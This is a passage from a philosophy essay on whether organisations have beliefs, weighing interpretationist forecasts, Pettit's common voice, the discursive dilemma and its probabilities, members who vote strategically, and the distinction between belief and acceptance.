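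A better reply is that our assumption about the managers comes from reasoning about Ford. To say what Ford's managers will want to do about large vehicles, we first have to work out what would be good for Ford, given its stock, its costs and its rivals. We then add only that the managers will do it. We never ask what would be good for the car in the same way. If the prediction depends mostly on the reasoning about Ford, the interpretation of the managers may be the redundant one.

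I find this reply convincing as an account of how people make such forecasts, but it doesn't show that groups have beliefs. To predict whether a guardian who manages a baby's inheritance will sell some shares, we ask what would be good for the baby, given the state of the market. We may know nothing else about the guardian. But the baby has no beliefs about shares. The forecast uses the baby's interests and the guardian's beliefs, and Backes could say that the Ford forecast likewise uses the company's interests and the executives' beliefs.

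To rule this out, Tollefsen needs forecasts based on the organisation's own beliefs as well as its interests. These might come from cases where the organisation acts on a view its decision-makers don't share, or from evidence that its view stays the same while the decision-makers come and go.

### When the staff change

If a tenth of a company's managers leave each year, regardless of how long they have been there, only about 12 per cent of the original managers remain after twenty years. A forecaster may still find that the company responds to petrol prices much as it always has. This looks like a pattern in the company's behaviour that doesn't depend on any particular set of people.

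Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's account of causation supports this way of thinking. Suppose someone boils water in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. Some particular molecule struck the glass at the point where it gave way, so in one sense that molecule caused the crack. But if it had missed, another would soon have cracked the glass, because the temperature of the water made it more or less certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit say that the higher-level property, here the temperature, "programs" for the effect, and the lower-level event, here the molecule's impact, produces it.

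Similarly, one executive signs the order for discounts, but if she had resigned the week before, her successor would have signed it. An explanation that mentions only her leaves out that the discounts would have happened anyway. A higher-level cause also doesn't have to be something separate from its parts. The water's temperature is real even though it consists in how the molecules move. So even a complete account of Ford in terms of its staff wouldn't by itself show that Ford has no beliefs.

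The pattern in the car's behaviour also survives a change of driver. If two people swap seats at a service station, the car will still stop at red lights, because both of them know what a red light means and want to avoid a crash. A pattern that survives changes of staff therefore can't be enough for group belief. Some predictions about the car do depend on who is driving, such as where it will go next. Similarly, if a new chief executive took Ford out of the truck business, that would show that at least some of our predictions about Ford had been about the previous chief executive.

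A company's roles may be all that keeps the pattern going. *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) starts from the idea that a corporation's agency is independent of the "successive waves of people" who fill its posts, and then offers an account of that agency that doesn't require a corporate mind. On this account, people create a status by collectively accepting that something has a certain function, and an institutional role is a special kind of status. A banknote has a status too, but it can perform its function lying in a drawer, whereas a finance director performs hers partly by acting intentionally as finance director. The role therefore works through the agency of whoever holds it.

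A shared role can explain why one finance director behaves much like the next, without supposing that the company has a mind. If successors behave alike only when they have the same instructions and incentives, the role is enough to explain the pattern. If the company's view of its market also survives changes in those instructions, and still guides decisions that nobody foresaw when writing them, there is more for a company-level belief to explain.

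### A Navy whose officers would not fire

Defenders of group belief usually look for evidence in cases where a group seems to believe something its members don't. Backes gives the example of a hiring committee that compromises on a candidate whom every member ranks second. Some philosophers would say the committee now believes that this candidate should get the job, although no member does. Backes thinks it reasonable to deny this. Attributing the belief to the committee also adds little predictive power, because we can already predict the appointment from the members' decision to compromise. Voting rules can produce sharper differences between group and members, including the "discursive dilemma", in which people whose individual views are consistent reach inconsistent majority judgements.

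An interpretationist needs more than a difference between a group's official view and its members' views. Backes says that we would have to be able to predict what the group will do by assuming that it is rational, but be unable to predict what its members will do by assuming that they are rational. He thinks it is largely an open question whether any convincing case meets this standard.

A reviewer suggested a version of the Navy example in which no officer thinks they should fire at a certain ship, but the rules of engagement require them all to, so the Navy fires. It seems natural to explain this by the Navy's belief that it should fire, since no officer believes that.

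Backes replies that, given the officers' position and purpose, we can reasonably assume they also believe they should follow the rules of engagement, even when the rules conflict with their personal opinions. That belief, or commitment, predicts that they will fire. The officers then have conflicting beliefs, and in one sense they think they should fire, although they would act differently if it were up to them.

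Anyone could have ascribed this belief in advance from what naval officers are there to do, which is how Dennett tells us to ascribe beliefs, so the reply isn't an after-the-fact excuse. But it changes what the summative view is about, because the forecast now rests only on what the officers think of their duties, not on what they think of the ship.

Some made-up figures show how much the case can prove. Suppose a navy meets 100 suspicious ships, and its rules call for firing at 30 of them. No officer ever privately thinks they should fire, but the navy fires at 28 of the 30 and at none of the others. Three forecasters predict each encounter:

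| What the forecaster uses | Correct forecasts out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| The officers' private opinions about firing | 72 |
| The officers' commitment to the rules | 98 |
| The navy's view of each ship, as its rules define hostility | 98 |

The figures would refute the view that private opinions are enough to predict the navy's behaviour. They wouldn't help to decide between Backes and Tollefsen, whose forecasts are equally good. A fourth forecaster who expected the navy to work as designed and follow its rules would also score 98, without ascribing beliefs to anyone.

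Read literally, Backes's standard is almost impossible to meet, because an organisation acts through its members and a forecast about one gives us a forecast about the other. If we predict that a gun will fire, for example, we can usually predict that somebody will fire it. A fairer standard would require a case where we can work out what the members will do only by first working out what the organisation believes.

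Suppose a radar operator records that a ship has turned towards the fleet, a radio operator records that it has ignored two warnings, and a third person knows that it sailed from an enemy port. None of them knows what the others know. A clerk who understands none of the entries passes on an authorisation to fire once they together meet the criteria for it, and the gun crew know only that they have permission. Nobody in the navy believes that the ship is hostile, but an outsider can predict the gunfire by asking what a rational navy would conclude from all its evidence.

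Critics could object even to this case in two ways. First, they could say that the outsider is relying on the design of the reporting system, which is the design stance again. This objection would be weaker if the navy also responded sensibly to new kinds of evidence in ways its procedures didn't lay down, but then some member would probably have to put the evidence together and might well form the belief. Second, they could say that someone who knew every member's beliefs and instructions could also have predicted the gunfire. That is surely true, but Nozick's Martians could likewise predict our behaviour from our neurons, so if the mere possibility of a lower-level forecast rules out the navy's beliefs, it threatens ours too. An interpretationist who follows Dennett will compare forecasts that use similar amounts of information and effort, and by that standard the outsider's may be better.

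Faria (2021), in *Group Belief*, defends a minimal version of the summative view, on which a group believes something only if at least one of its members does. On that view, the navy in this example doesn't believe the ship is hostile, however well that belief would predict the navy's gunfire. An interpretationist who thinks the forecast depends on the navy's view has to say that the navy believes the ship is hostile.

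### Traffic, markets and a common voice

Pettit believes that some groups have minds. As Overgaard and Salice (2019) report in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, he agrees with Gilbert that a group can hold attitudes that none of its members hold, and he doesn't think this requires collective consciousness. But he doubts that we could discover such a group just by watching it from outside, and in 2014 he set out a dilemma for anyone who thinks we could.

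When a collection of people behaves as if it had beliefs and desires, the people's own aims may explain the pattern. For example, when petrol prices rise, large cars become cheaper and small ones more expensive, as if the car market wanted to save fuel. But each buyer only wants to drive cheaply and each seller only wants a good price. Once we know this, we have no reason to credit the market with an aim.

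When traffic blocks an ambulance, the drivers' separate aims explain the whole jam. Each driver is only trying to get home and has closed the gap in front, though together they may block the ambulance so thoroughly that the traffic seems to be doing it on purpose.

The other possibility is that the members' separate aims don't explain the pattern. Suppose the ambulance turns off into the side streets and, wherever it goes, cars pull out and block its way before their drivers could have seen it. We would suspect that the drivers were in touch and had agreed to stop the ambulance, not that the traffic had developed a mind. Pettit thinks a pattern of this kind is believable only if the members are committed to a common voice, meaning that they hold themselves to what the group says and act on it.

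So in neither case is the pattern alone enough for the group to have beliefs. This is a problem for Tollefsen's argument, even though Pettit shares her conclusion. Ford may well have beliefs, but if it does, that is because its managers have committed themselves to acting on a single set of company views. Our success in forecasting its discounts is at best a sign of that commitment.

Pettit may have left out the possibility that patterns can also arise by selection. If car makers that misjudge demand go bankrupt, the survivors will look as though they understand it, whether or not anyone planned their behaviour. This explanation doesn't depend on a common voice or on what the members were trying to do. It is weaker for an individual company than for an industry, because there is no particular reason to expect a firm that survived by luck to respond well to the next change in petrol prices.

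Pettit attributes a mind to a group because we can hold a conversation with it. We can ask Ford why it is offering discounts after saying that it wouldn't. A spokesperson can give reasons, admit that circumstances have changed or withdraw the earlier statement, and the company is then answerable for what she has said. Nobody can speak for the traffic in this way. An ambulance driver can get each motorist to move over, but no motorist can promise that the others will.

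Backes could object that we are only talking to the spokesperson. The best answer is to look at what happens after she speaks. Nothing changes at Ford if she gives her private opinion of trucks, but if she announces a company decision, dealers change their prices and accountants revise their budgets. We can check whether other people's conduct follows from what she said, so the test by conversation is also partly a test by prediction.

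An organisation can speak with one voice and still be insincere, as Brown and Williamson's denials about smoking showed. We can learn from conversation that there is a single party to hold to its word without learning what that party believes.

It is also unclear how a group could acquire such a voice. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, notes that for Pettit a set of individuals becomes an agent when it "gets its act together" by undertaking to reason as a group. But undertaking something is what agents do, so it seems the individuals would already have to be a group agent in order to become one. In practice most companies avoid this problem, since a few founders sign papers and later employees join an organisation that already has procedures. Each founder can intend to follow those procedures before the company exists. But if individual intentions are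 enough to start a company, a critic will ask why they aren't enough to explain its behaviour afterwards.

### What group beliefs explain

Critics have pressed this question hardest about science. Gilbert holds, roughly, that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. A member who openly contradicts the group's belief lets the others down and can expect a rebuke. She has argued that such beliefs help explain why scientific communities are so stable, why they neglect some lines of inquiry, and why outsiders so often bring about change. Outsiders are free to challenge the beliefs because they haven't joined the commitment.

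This is the sort of extra predictive power that Tollefsen needs, because it lets us predict who is likely to break with a scientific consensus. But Andersen (2017) points out a simpler explanation that doesn't involve collective belief. Scientists learn during their training to see things in certain ways, so people trained in another field have an advantage when a problem requires a different way of looking.

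The two explanations make different predictions about some people. A physicist who trained in a field and then left it is free of the group's commitment but still has the training. If Gilbert is right, people like this should challenge the consensus unusually often. A chemist who moves into the field and becomes a full member has taken on the commitment but brings different training, so on the simpler explanation she is the more likely challenger. Real cases are rarely this clear, since the physicist may have left because she already disagreed with her colleagues. Andersen argues that Gilbert's account is inherently hard to test because the data it needs are hard to interpret.

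In *Is there collective scientific knowledge?* (2011), Melinda Fagan argues that Gilbert's collective beliefs don't explain scientific change any better than accounts that do without them. If she is right, the case for collective beliefs loses its main premise, that our best explanations include them. In *Collective Scientific Knowledge* (2012), she accepts that scientists produce knowledge collectively in several respects. But she finds the support for knowledge that belongs to the group independently of its members less clear, because relations among the members' beliefs also explain the examples.

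How far this counts against interpretationism depends on what those relations are. If they include who trusts whom, who reports to whom and who has agreed to keep quiet, a full description could be very long. A forecaster who assumes only that the laboratory believes its rival's result is wrong might predict nearly as much with far less effort. By Dennett's standard, that would count in favour of the shorter description. Fagan shows that we can explain the examples without group beliefs, but not how easily we could have predicted them that way.

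*Do Scientific Communities Understand?* (Khalifa and Goldberg, 2025) similarly treats statements such as "biologists understand how cells divide" as loose talk about how a scientific community helps individual scientists to understand things. Understanding isn't the same as belief, so one could accept this account and still think that a well-organised laboratory has beliefs. A discipline is also a harder case for group belief than a company, since it has no board to settle its views.

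Paul Thagard's target in 2010 was closer to Tollefsen's. Economists writing about the financial crisis of 2008 often described what banks and governments believed, wanted or feared. Thagard argued that these descriptions are best read as metaphors that point to a complicated set of social and psychological mechanisms, including what happens in individual brains. An interpretationist can accept most of this and still ask how useful the metaphors are. If someone could have predicted a bank's lending in 2007 by attributing beliefs to it, and nobody could have traced the mechanisms in time, the metaphor had the added predictive power that Backes says is missing. Descriptions written after the crash can't show that anyone could have made that prediction.

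## What voting models show about group judgements

Voting theory provides the most precise candidates for the divergence cases that Backes asks for. Some voting rules commit a group to a view that most of its members reject, and we can work out which rules do this and how often.

### A court that contradicts itself

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Suppose a court must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q). List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court whose three judges disagree like this:

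| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority view isn't. The court finds, by two votes to one each time, that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. This can happen because only Judge 1 belongs to both the majority that finds the contract valid and the majority that finds it was broken. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because a group in this position has to either contradict itself or overrule a majority of its members on at least one question.

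List and Pettit proved that no other voting rule can avoid the problem while keeping three features of majority voting:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every combination of opinions that members might hold, as long as each member is consistent and has a view on every question.
- **Anonymity.** Everyone's opinion counts equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap opinions.
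- **Systematicity.** The group's view on a proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem shows that no rule with these features can guarantee group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgements are complete if, for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its denial, consistent if the group never accepts both, and deductively closed if the group accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who have to judge p, q, "p and q" and the denial of "p and q".

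The court's votes contain most of a proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, the rule can look only at how many votes a proposition gets and must treat propositions with equal votes alike. Here p, q and the denial of "p and q" get two votes each, so the court must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q" while accepting neither p nor q. The same argument works for any larger odd number of voters if each of the three propositions has a majority of one. With an even number, half the members can accept "p and q" while the other half deny it, and the group must then accept both "p and q" and its denial, or neither.

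A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. It could let its directors decide, which gives up anonymity. Majority voting is also consistent if the members happen to have opinions that allow them to be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side. The group's views are then those of the member in the middle. In both cases, any view the group has is also some particular person's. The group could instead require more than a bare majority, but then it would often have no view at all. The remaining option is to give up systematicity, and the case for group beliefs beyond the members' own depends on groups that do so.

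### Letting the premises decide

The usual way to give up systematicity is the premise-based procedure, in which members vote only on the premises and the group accepts whatever follows. The court would find a valid contract and a breach, and would therefore hold the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think the defendant is not liable.

A group that votes separately on three premises can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. One worker doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work and the third doubts that they can bear the loss. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the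 group decides to give up the pay rise even though every worker opposes doing so.

Lars Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* (2019) takes a further case from Dietrich and List, in which different subgroups judge different premises. To adapt it to a navy, suppose the intelligence officers decide whether a ship carries missiles, and the lawyers decide whether carrying missiles would make it hostile. The intelligence officers are sure it carries missiles but don't think this makes it hostile. The lawyers think missiles would make it hostile but don't believe it has any. Nobody thinks the ship is hostile, yet the navy concludes that it is. Unlike the radar and radio operators in the earlier navy example, everyone has a view about the ship as a whole, and the navy's view contradicts all of them.

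A group's judgement depends on its voting procedure as well as its members' opinions. If the court had voted only on liability, which is the conclusion-based procedure, it would have found the defendant not liable. Two groups with the same mix of opinions among their members can therefore reach opposite views, which Tollefsen, List and Pettit all treat as a reason to ascribe views to the group itself. But *Group Agency and Supervenience*, also by List and Pettit, argues that a rational group's judgement on one proposition still has to depend on its members' judgements across many propositions. Anyone who knows those judgements and the voting rule can work out what the group will conclude.

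### How often the conflict arises

A member can hold one of four consistent opinions about p and q: both are true, only p is, only q is, or neither is. Three members' opinions can combine in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. The conflict arises only when one member accepts both, one accepts only p and one accepts only q. The members can divide those three opinions among themselves in six ways, so if every opinion is equally likely and the members judge independently, the conflict arises in 6 of 64 cases, or 9.4 per cent.

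List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculates the same figure for three members. The share rises to 21.6 per cent with 11 members and 24.9 per cent with 31, then levels off at 25 per cent. This is because a majority accepts p half the time and q half the time, so majorities accept both in a quarter of cases. In a large group, only about a quarter of the members accept both p and q, so there is almost never a majority for the conclusion.

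These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all four opinions are equally likely. If 26 per cent of people tend to accept both premises, 25 per cent only p, 25 per cent only q and 24 per cent neither, each premise has 51 per cent support, and List shows that the conflict becomes almost certain as the group grows. If the shares are 24, 27, 25 and 24 per cent, in the same order, support for q is only 49 per cent, and the chance of conflict eventually falls towards zero. Such small differences hardly matter to a committee of three, for which both sets of shares give a chance of conflict a little under 10 per cent. That chance cannot exceed 22 per cent for any set of shares if the members judge independently and the probability of holding each opinion is the same for every member.

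List's 2005 version, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, also considers the assumption that every way of dividing the members among the four opinions is equally likely. Three members can divide in 20 ways, only one of which produces the conflict, so the share falls to 5 per cent. In large groups it approaches 12.5 per cent. List suggests that the conflict is likely under plausible conditions, but his figures come from assumptions about opinions, not from records of votes. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that many critics have attacked the equal-likelihood assumption, and that List's was the only known earlier study of how likely the conflict is.

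### What the group's view adds to a forecast

To measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses by looking only at members' views on the conclusion, suppose a committee of three uses the premise-based procedure and all 64 combinations of judgements on the premises are equally likely.

| What the forecaster knows | Facts needed | Correct forecasts out of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each member's view of the conclusion | 3 | 58 |
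| Each member's view of both premises | 6 | 64 |
| The committee's own findings on the premises | 2 | 64 |

The last forecaster does best with the least information, and by Dennett's standard that is a reason to describe the committee as having views of its own. But the committee usually reaches its findings and its conclusion in the same meeting, so the findings may come too late to be much use to a forecaster. And a forecaster who knows that the committee always derives its conclusion from its premises is using the design stance.

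A better test would be a group that has put its views on record and has no rule for what to do next. List and Pettit describe a party that announces in January that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence, each time after a majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A forecaster who assumes that the party is rational will expect it to cut other spending or go back on an earlier promise, even if most members want to do neither. This prediction is coarse, but it does depend on the assumption that the party is rational. The party could still refute it by standing by both promises and refusing to cut other spending.

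The premise-based procedure can also make a group's views fit the facts better than its members' views do. Suppose p and q are both true, and each of 101 members has a 60 per cent chance of being right about each, independently of everything else. A member accepts "p and q" only if they are right about both, so about 36 per cent of members accept it, and a majority almost never does. But each premise has a 98 per cent chance of getting a majority, so the group reaches the true conclusion about 96 per cent of the time. Predictions based only on what the evidence supports would therefore usually be right about the group, even though they would be wrong about most of its members.

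List's general result is that when both premises are true and members judge each one correctly more than 50 but less than about 71 per cent of the time, the conflict becomes almost certain in large groups. Above 71 per cent, most members get both premises right and the conflict disappears. The result depends on members judging the two premises independently. If whoever is right about p is also right about q, the majority never contradicts itself. Even when the conflict arises, someone who polled the members on the premises could predict the group just as well as someone who reasoned from the evidence. So interpretationists can use these models to show that predicting the group as a whole is sometimes easier, but not that it is ever the only way.

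### A party that votes against what it knows

All of this assumes that members vote honestly. Moen argues that they often have good reason not to, and that this undermines the case for group beliefs even if interpretationism is true.

In his 2019 example, a political party uses the premise-based procedure to decide whether to support policies that would reduce greenhouse-gas emissions. Its members vote on whether emissions cause global warming, and on whether the party should support the policies if they do. Every member believes that emissions cause warming. But two-thirds of them don't think it follows that the party should support the policies, and they care mostly about blocking the policies. So they also vote against the claim about warming, and the party officially denies something that all its members believe.

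In this example, the members who lie about warming already have the votes to reject the second premise, so the policy would fail even if everyone were honest. Moen answers that the lie gives them extra protection in case others change their minds or lie. The example also depends on reading "if" in its everyday sense. In elementary logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the party would contradict itself by rejecting both premises.

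*Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) gives a version in which lying makes a difference. The party will support the policies if emissions cause warming and cutting them will neither harm the economy nor intolerably limit people's freedom.

| | Emissions cause warming | No harm to the economy | No intolerable loss of freedom | Support the policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
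| Member B | Yes, but votes no | No | Yes, but votes no | No |
| Member C | Yes, but votes no | Yes, but votes no | No | No |
| Party if all are honest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Party after the lies | No | No | No | No |

If everyone voted honestly, the party would support policies that two of its three members oppose. But B could prevent this by lying only about freedom, or C by lying only about the economy. They have a reason to lie about warming as well only if they aren't sure how the others will vote. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts that such uncertainty is needed to explain the lie about warming.

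Moen objects that we predict a rational agent's beliefs from its evidence, and the party's evidence for warming is overwhelming. List and Pettit call members the "eyes and ears" of their group, but these members deliberately misreport what they see. Dennett would explain a false belief by misleading surroundings or the effort of finding out more. Neither applies here, because the members have the information and keep it out of the vote. We can explain the party's denial of warming only by looking at what members B and C want. Moen concludes that the party has malfunctioned as an agent and that we should treat it as a collection of people.

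A group can also deny what its members believe even when no member cares about the policy. Moen reports an example from List and Pettit in which members slightly prefer agreeing with the others to telling the truth. If each expects all the others to vote against a claim, no single vote will change the result, so everyone votes against it, even if they all believe it.

### When honesty pays

Whether a member gains by lying depends on the voting rule and on what the members care about. Moen's example is a committee that will give a young academic tenure if and only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. As in the court example, the members' opinions follow a pattern in which A thinks she is both, B thinks she is a good researcher but not a good teacher, and C thinks she is a good teacher but not a good researcher.

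Suppose the committee votes on the premises (whether she is a good researcher and whether she is a good teacher), but B and C care only about denying her tenure. B will say that she is a poor researcher and C that she is a poor teacher, though neither believes what they say. The committee will then record that she is poor at both, although two of its three members think well of her research and two think well of her teaching. If B and C care instead about getting the reasons right, they have no motive to lie, and she gets tenure. Members who care only about tenure can be honest if the committee votes only on tenure.

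Dietrich and List have stated the general conditions under which no member can gain by lying. They concern only the propositions that members care about. The group's view on each of those must depend only on what members think of that proposition, and additional yes votes must never turn the group's yes into a no. Majority voting on every question meets both conditions whatever members care about, but it made the court contradict itself. If a group wants to be consistent and can't know in advance what its members will care about, the only rules that meet both conditions either make one member a dictator or can overrule a unanimous group.

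List and Pettit suggest encouraging members to value honesty, for example by creating a culture in which they approve of colleagues who say what they think. Moen replies that this works only if members know one another's real opinions, want one another's approval and get it for being honest. He doubts that honest members would get approval in the party, where most members like what the lie achieves. Lying is also less attractive when it is risky. An engineer who signs a false safety report may lose her job, and a judge has to publish reasons that other lawyers will check. Moen's objection is therefore strongest for groups like parties, whose members risk little by voting against what they believe.

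### Whether lying defeats prediction

Moen also relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to the theorem, any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards lying. But the theorem doesn't show how common the situations that reward lying are.

For a committee of three, we can count the cases in which a member could gain by lying. Suppose members care only about the conclusion and know one another's opinions. A member who accepts the conclusion already votes for both premises, so she has nothing to gain by lying. A member who rejects it can gain only if the group is about to accept it and his vote on a premise is decisive, which happens only in the six of the 64 cases where the dilemma arises. Moen's objection and the argument for group beliefs therefore apply to the same cases, and if members lie in all six, the group never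 departs from the majority's view of the conclusion.

Lying becomes more common when members don't know how the others will vote. If lying carries no penalty, anyone who opposes the conclusion may as well vote against both premises. The group then accepts a premise only if at least two members accept the conclusion, which happens in 10 of the 64 cases. A majority believes p in 32 cases, so in 22 cases, about a third of the total, the group officially denies p although most members believe it. But in all 64, the group's decision matches the majority's view of the conclusion.

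When a group lies, its stated reasons are a poor guide to its evidence, but its decisions are easier to predict. This weakens Moen's claim that the party's behaviour is unintelligible, since a forecaster who knew the party was determined to block the policies could have expected it to deny anything that would commit it to them. But it supports his claim that we don't need the party's beliefs, because a poll of members' views on the policies would also have predicted its decision.

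*Groups as fictional agents* extends the argument to whoever decides what the group votes on. In a group with the court's pattern of opinions, a chair who puts only the conclusion to a vote will get a no, and one who puts the premises to a vote will get a yes. Moen says we can explain either result by what the chair wanted. But he infers what the chair wanted from the chair's choice, and this kind of explanation fits any result. Likewise, he takes members' honest votes on the premises to show that they cared about the premises. To predict the group, a forecaster would have to know beforehand what the members and the chair wanted, and an outsider may find it easier to learn what the group has already said and done.

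Moen concludes that group agency is at most a useful fiction. Scholars of international relations, for example, model a country as wanting to cut its defence spending if it believes its rival will do the same, without thinking that the country has a mind. He defends this conclusion with a principle of parsimony, that we should ascribe no more mentality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. Explaining the party through its members assumes fewer minds than if we also ascribed one to the party, but it takes much more information, because we need to know what each of the three members believes, wants and expects the others to do. Anyone who follows Dennett in weighing predictive power against effort will care more about the amount of information than about the number of minds.

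Moen also considers whether individuals do the same thing as the party. He imagines Linda, who rejects the evidence that emissions cause warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does now. She would accept the evidence if it had no bearing on her consumption. Nobody would conclude that Linda has no beliefs. Moen thinks the comparison with the party fails because no agents inside her privately accept the evidence and vote against it. Economists do model self-control as a contest between a far-sighted planner and several short-sighted doers, but he thinks the strategies involved are the individual's own.

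He is right that Linda and the party differ inside, but under interpretationism we judge both by their behaviour. If her denial doesn't stop her from being a believer, a similar denial alone can't disqualify the party. The inner difference does affect whether there is a better way to make the forecast, because we can interview the party's members but there is nobody inside Linda to interview.

We could also look at what Linda and the party do when the policies aren't at stake. If Linda has talked herself out of believing in warming, she may buy a house on a low-lying coast. The party may refuse to put its headquarters there, because its members all know that emissions cause warming. The party may then be best interpreted as believing this too and denying it for advantage, much as Brown and Williamson did about smoking. Moen says we have no good reason to think that the party's judgement is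 insincere, but its choice of headquarters would give us one. However, the members' own beliefs would explain that choice just as well as a belief held by the party.

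## What outward behaviour leaves undecided

The party in Moen's example might believe its official denial of global warming, or it might believe in warming and be insincere. Or it might have no belief about warming and only accept the denial as a basis for its votes and speeches. Several philosophers, whom Gilbert calls "rejectionists", think that groups only ever accept claims and never believe them. If they are right, Tollefsen's conclusion fails even if we can predict the behaviour of organisations and not just that of their members.

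To accept a proposition, in Cohen's sense, is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. A trial lawyer may believe that her client is guilty but not accept it when writing her closing speech. A scientist may accept an unproven hypothesis while working out how to test it.

### Why groups might only accept things

Cohen denies that organisations have beliefs because belief, as he understands it, involves feeling, and organisations lack the chemistry and physiology that feelings need. In *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, Gilbert and Pilchman report two objections to this account. Raimo Tuomela suspects that the supposed feeling is little more than the thought that the proposition is true. Leslie Stevenson points out that a widow may feel that her husband is in the house while knowing that he is dead, so the feeling can occur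 without the belief.

Overgaard and Salice's newer argument avoids Stevenson's example. They hold that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to access its content in a conscious judgement. On this view, if groups aren't conscious, they have no beliefs. An interpretationist will reject this requirement, and nobody could test it by watching what a company does.

K. Brad Wray and Anthonie Meijers argue that belief responds to evidence, whereas groups adopt views to suit their practical goals. A car maker might adopt an optimistic sales forecast to reassure the banks. Wray adds that if we call such views beliefs, groups will seem irrational, because they will keep changing them for reasons unrelated to truth. But de Ridder (2022) notes, in discussing wishful thinking in *Group belief reconceived*, that individuals' beliefs don't always follow the evidence either. Still, a person who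 noticed that she held a view only because it suited her would find it hard to keep believing it, whereas a board can record in its minutes that it adopted a forecast to please the banks and keep using it.

Raul Hakli argues that belief is involuntary. Nobody can come to believe that a door is open just by deciding to, though anyone can open it and see that it is. But a board can adopt a position by voting for it, so Hakli concludes that the views groups form in this way are acceptances rather than beliefs.

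Gilbert's replies rely on her theory that group belief is a joint commitment of the members. Suppose one of six strangers in a train compartment says it is stuffy, and the others agree. On her theory they now have a collective belief, and sharing it makes them a group. Whoever accepts a view has to will the acceptance, but this group didn't exist beforehand, so it couldn't have willed anything. The example helps less with Ford, which existed long before its current view of the truck market. For groups that already exist, Gilbert and Pilchman describe a department meeting at which someone says the meeting has gone on long enough and everyone murmurs agreement. The members all exercised their wills, but the department never resolved to hold this view.

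Their other example is a couple, Fran and Trudy, who decide that they need to believe that their future is bright. Gilbert says that this decision doesn't give them the belief, and that they still have to make a new commitment, for instance by one saying that the future is bright and the other agreeing. Hakli answers that making this commitment requires nothing special. Gilbert and Pilchman reply that the couple might be interrupted, change their minds or lose interest. But someone who decides to raise an arm can also be interrupted, and raising an arm is still voluntary, so Hakli's argument seems stronger here.

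Gilbert and Pilchman describe the debate as "something of a stalemate". They blame the method, because philosophers worked out the distinction between belief and acceptance by thinking about individuals, and it may not fit groups. Gilbert had already raised the question of method in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002). Tollefsen can't easily make this argument, because Dennett's account is meant to apply to people, animals and machines alike.

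In 2003 she suggested instead that anyone who accepts a proposition believes it to some degree. Backes objects that people often accept a claim for the sake of argument without believing it at all. She also argued that philosophers who deny that groups have beliefs will have to deny that they accept things too. One reason to think so is that adopting a policy for a purpose seems to require a belief about what the policy will achieve. If a board accepts a forecast to reassure the banks, it presumably believes that the forecast will reassure them. A rejectionist could say that the board only accepts this as well, but then the same question arises about that acceptance. The rejectionist could also say that the board's members believe it, but that leads back to the dispute about whether we are really predicting the members' behaviour.

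### Testing for acceptance

Backes argues that we can't tell belief and acceptance apart by watching what an agent does. If someone wants to go to the bank and turns left, they may believe that the bank is on the left or only accept it. We can likewise predict the discount as well from "Ford accepts that people buy fewer large vehicles when petrol is expensive" as from "Ford believes" it. He suggests that an interpretationist could adopt the weaker view that anything predictable from the intentional stance is either a believer or an accepter. Tollefsen's forecasts would then no longer show that Ford has beliefs.

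He also says that none of the usual criteria for telling belief from acceptance concerns observable behaviour. That seems wrong about at least one. According to Gilbert and Pilchman, rejectionists typically say that acceptance depends on context and belief doesn't. If so, the difference should show in behaviour across contexts. For example, the lawyer may argue in court that her client is not a thief, but she won't ask him to look after her house.

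The Ford example covers only one context, pricing. Suppose Ford discounts its large vehicles, and we then look at its factory schedules and its finance arm's forecast of what leased trucks will be worth in three years. If Ford believes that expensive petrol puts people off trucks, and expects petrol to stay expensive, both should reflect weaker demand. If it accepts this only when setting prices, both may stay the same.

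Wray's and Meijers's point about goals suggests another test, which is to see what happens when a view stops being useful. Suppose Ford adopts a gloomy forecast during wage negotiations. If Ford drops the forecast the week after the unions sign, with no new sales figures, it had probably only accepted it. If Ford revises the forecast only when the sales figures change, the forecast looks more like a belief.

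Neither test is conclusive. A company may act inconsistently because its departments don't share information, as happened with the FBI's offices before September 2001. We could check whether the inconsistency remains once everyone has the same information. A company that accepts something in every context is a harder case. An oil company might tell all its departments to assume that oil will cost $70 a barrel, and revise the figure whenever the evidence changes. It could then behave just as we would expect if it believed the figure.

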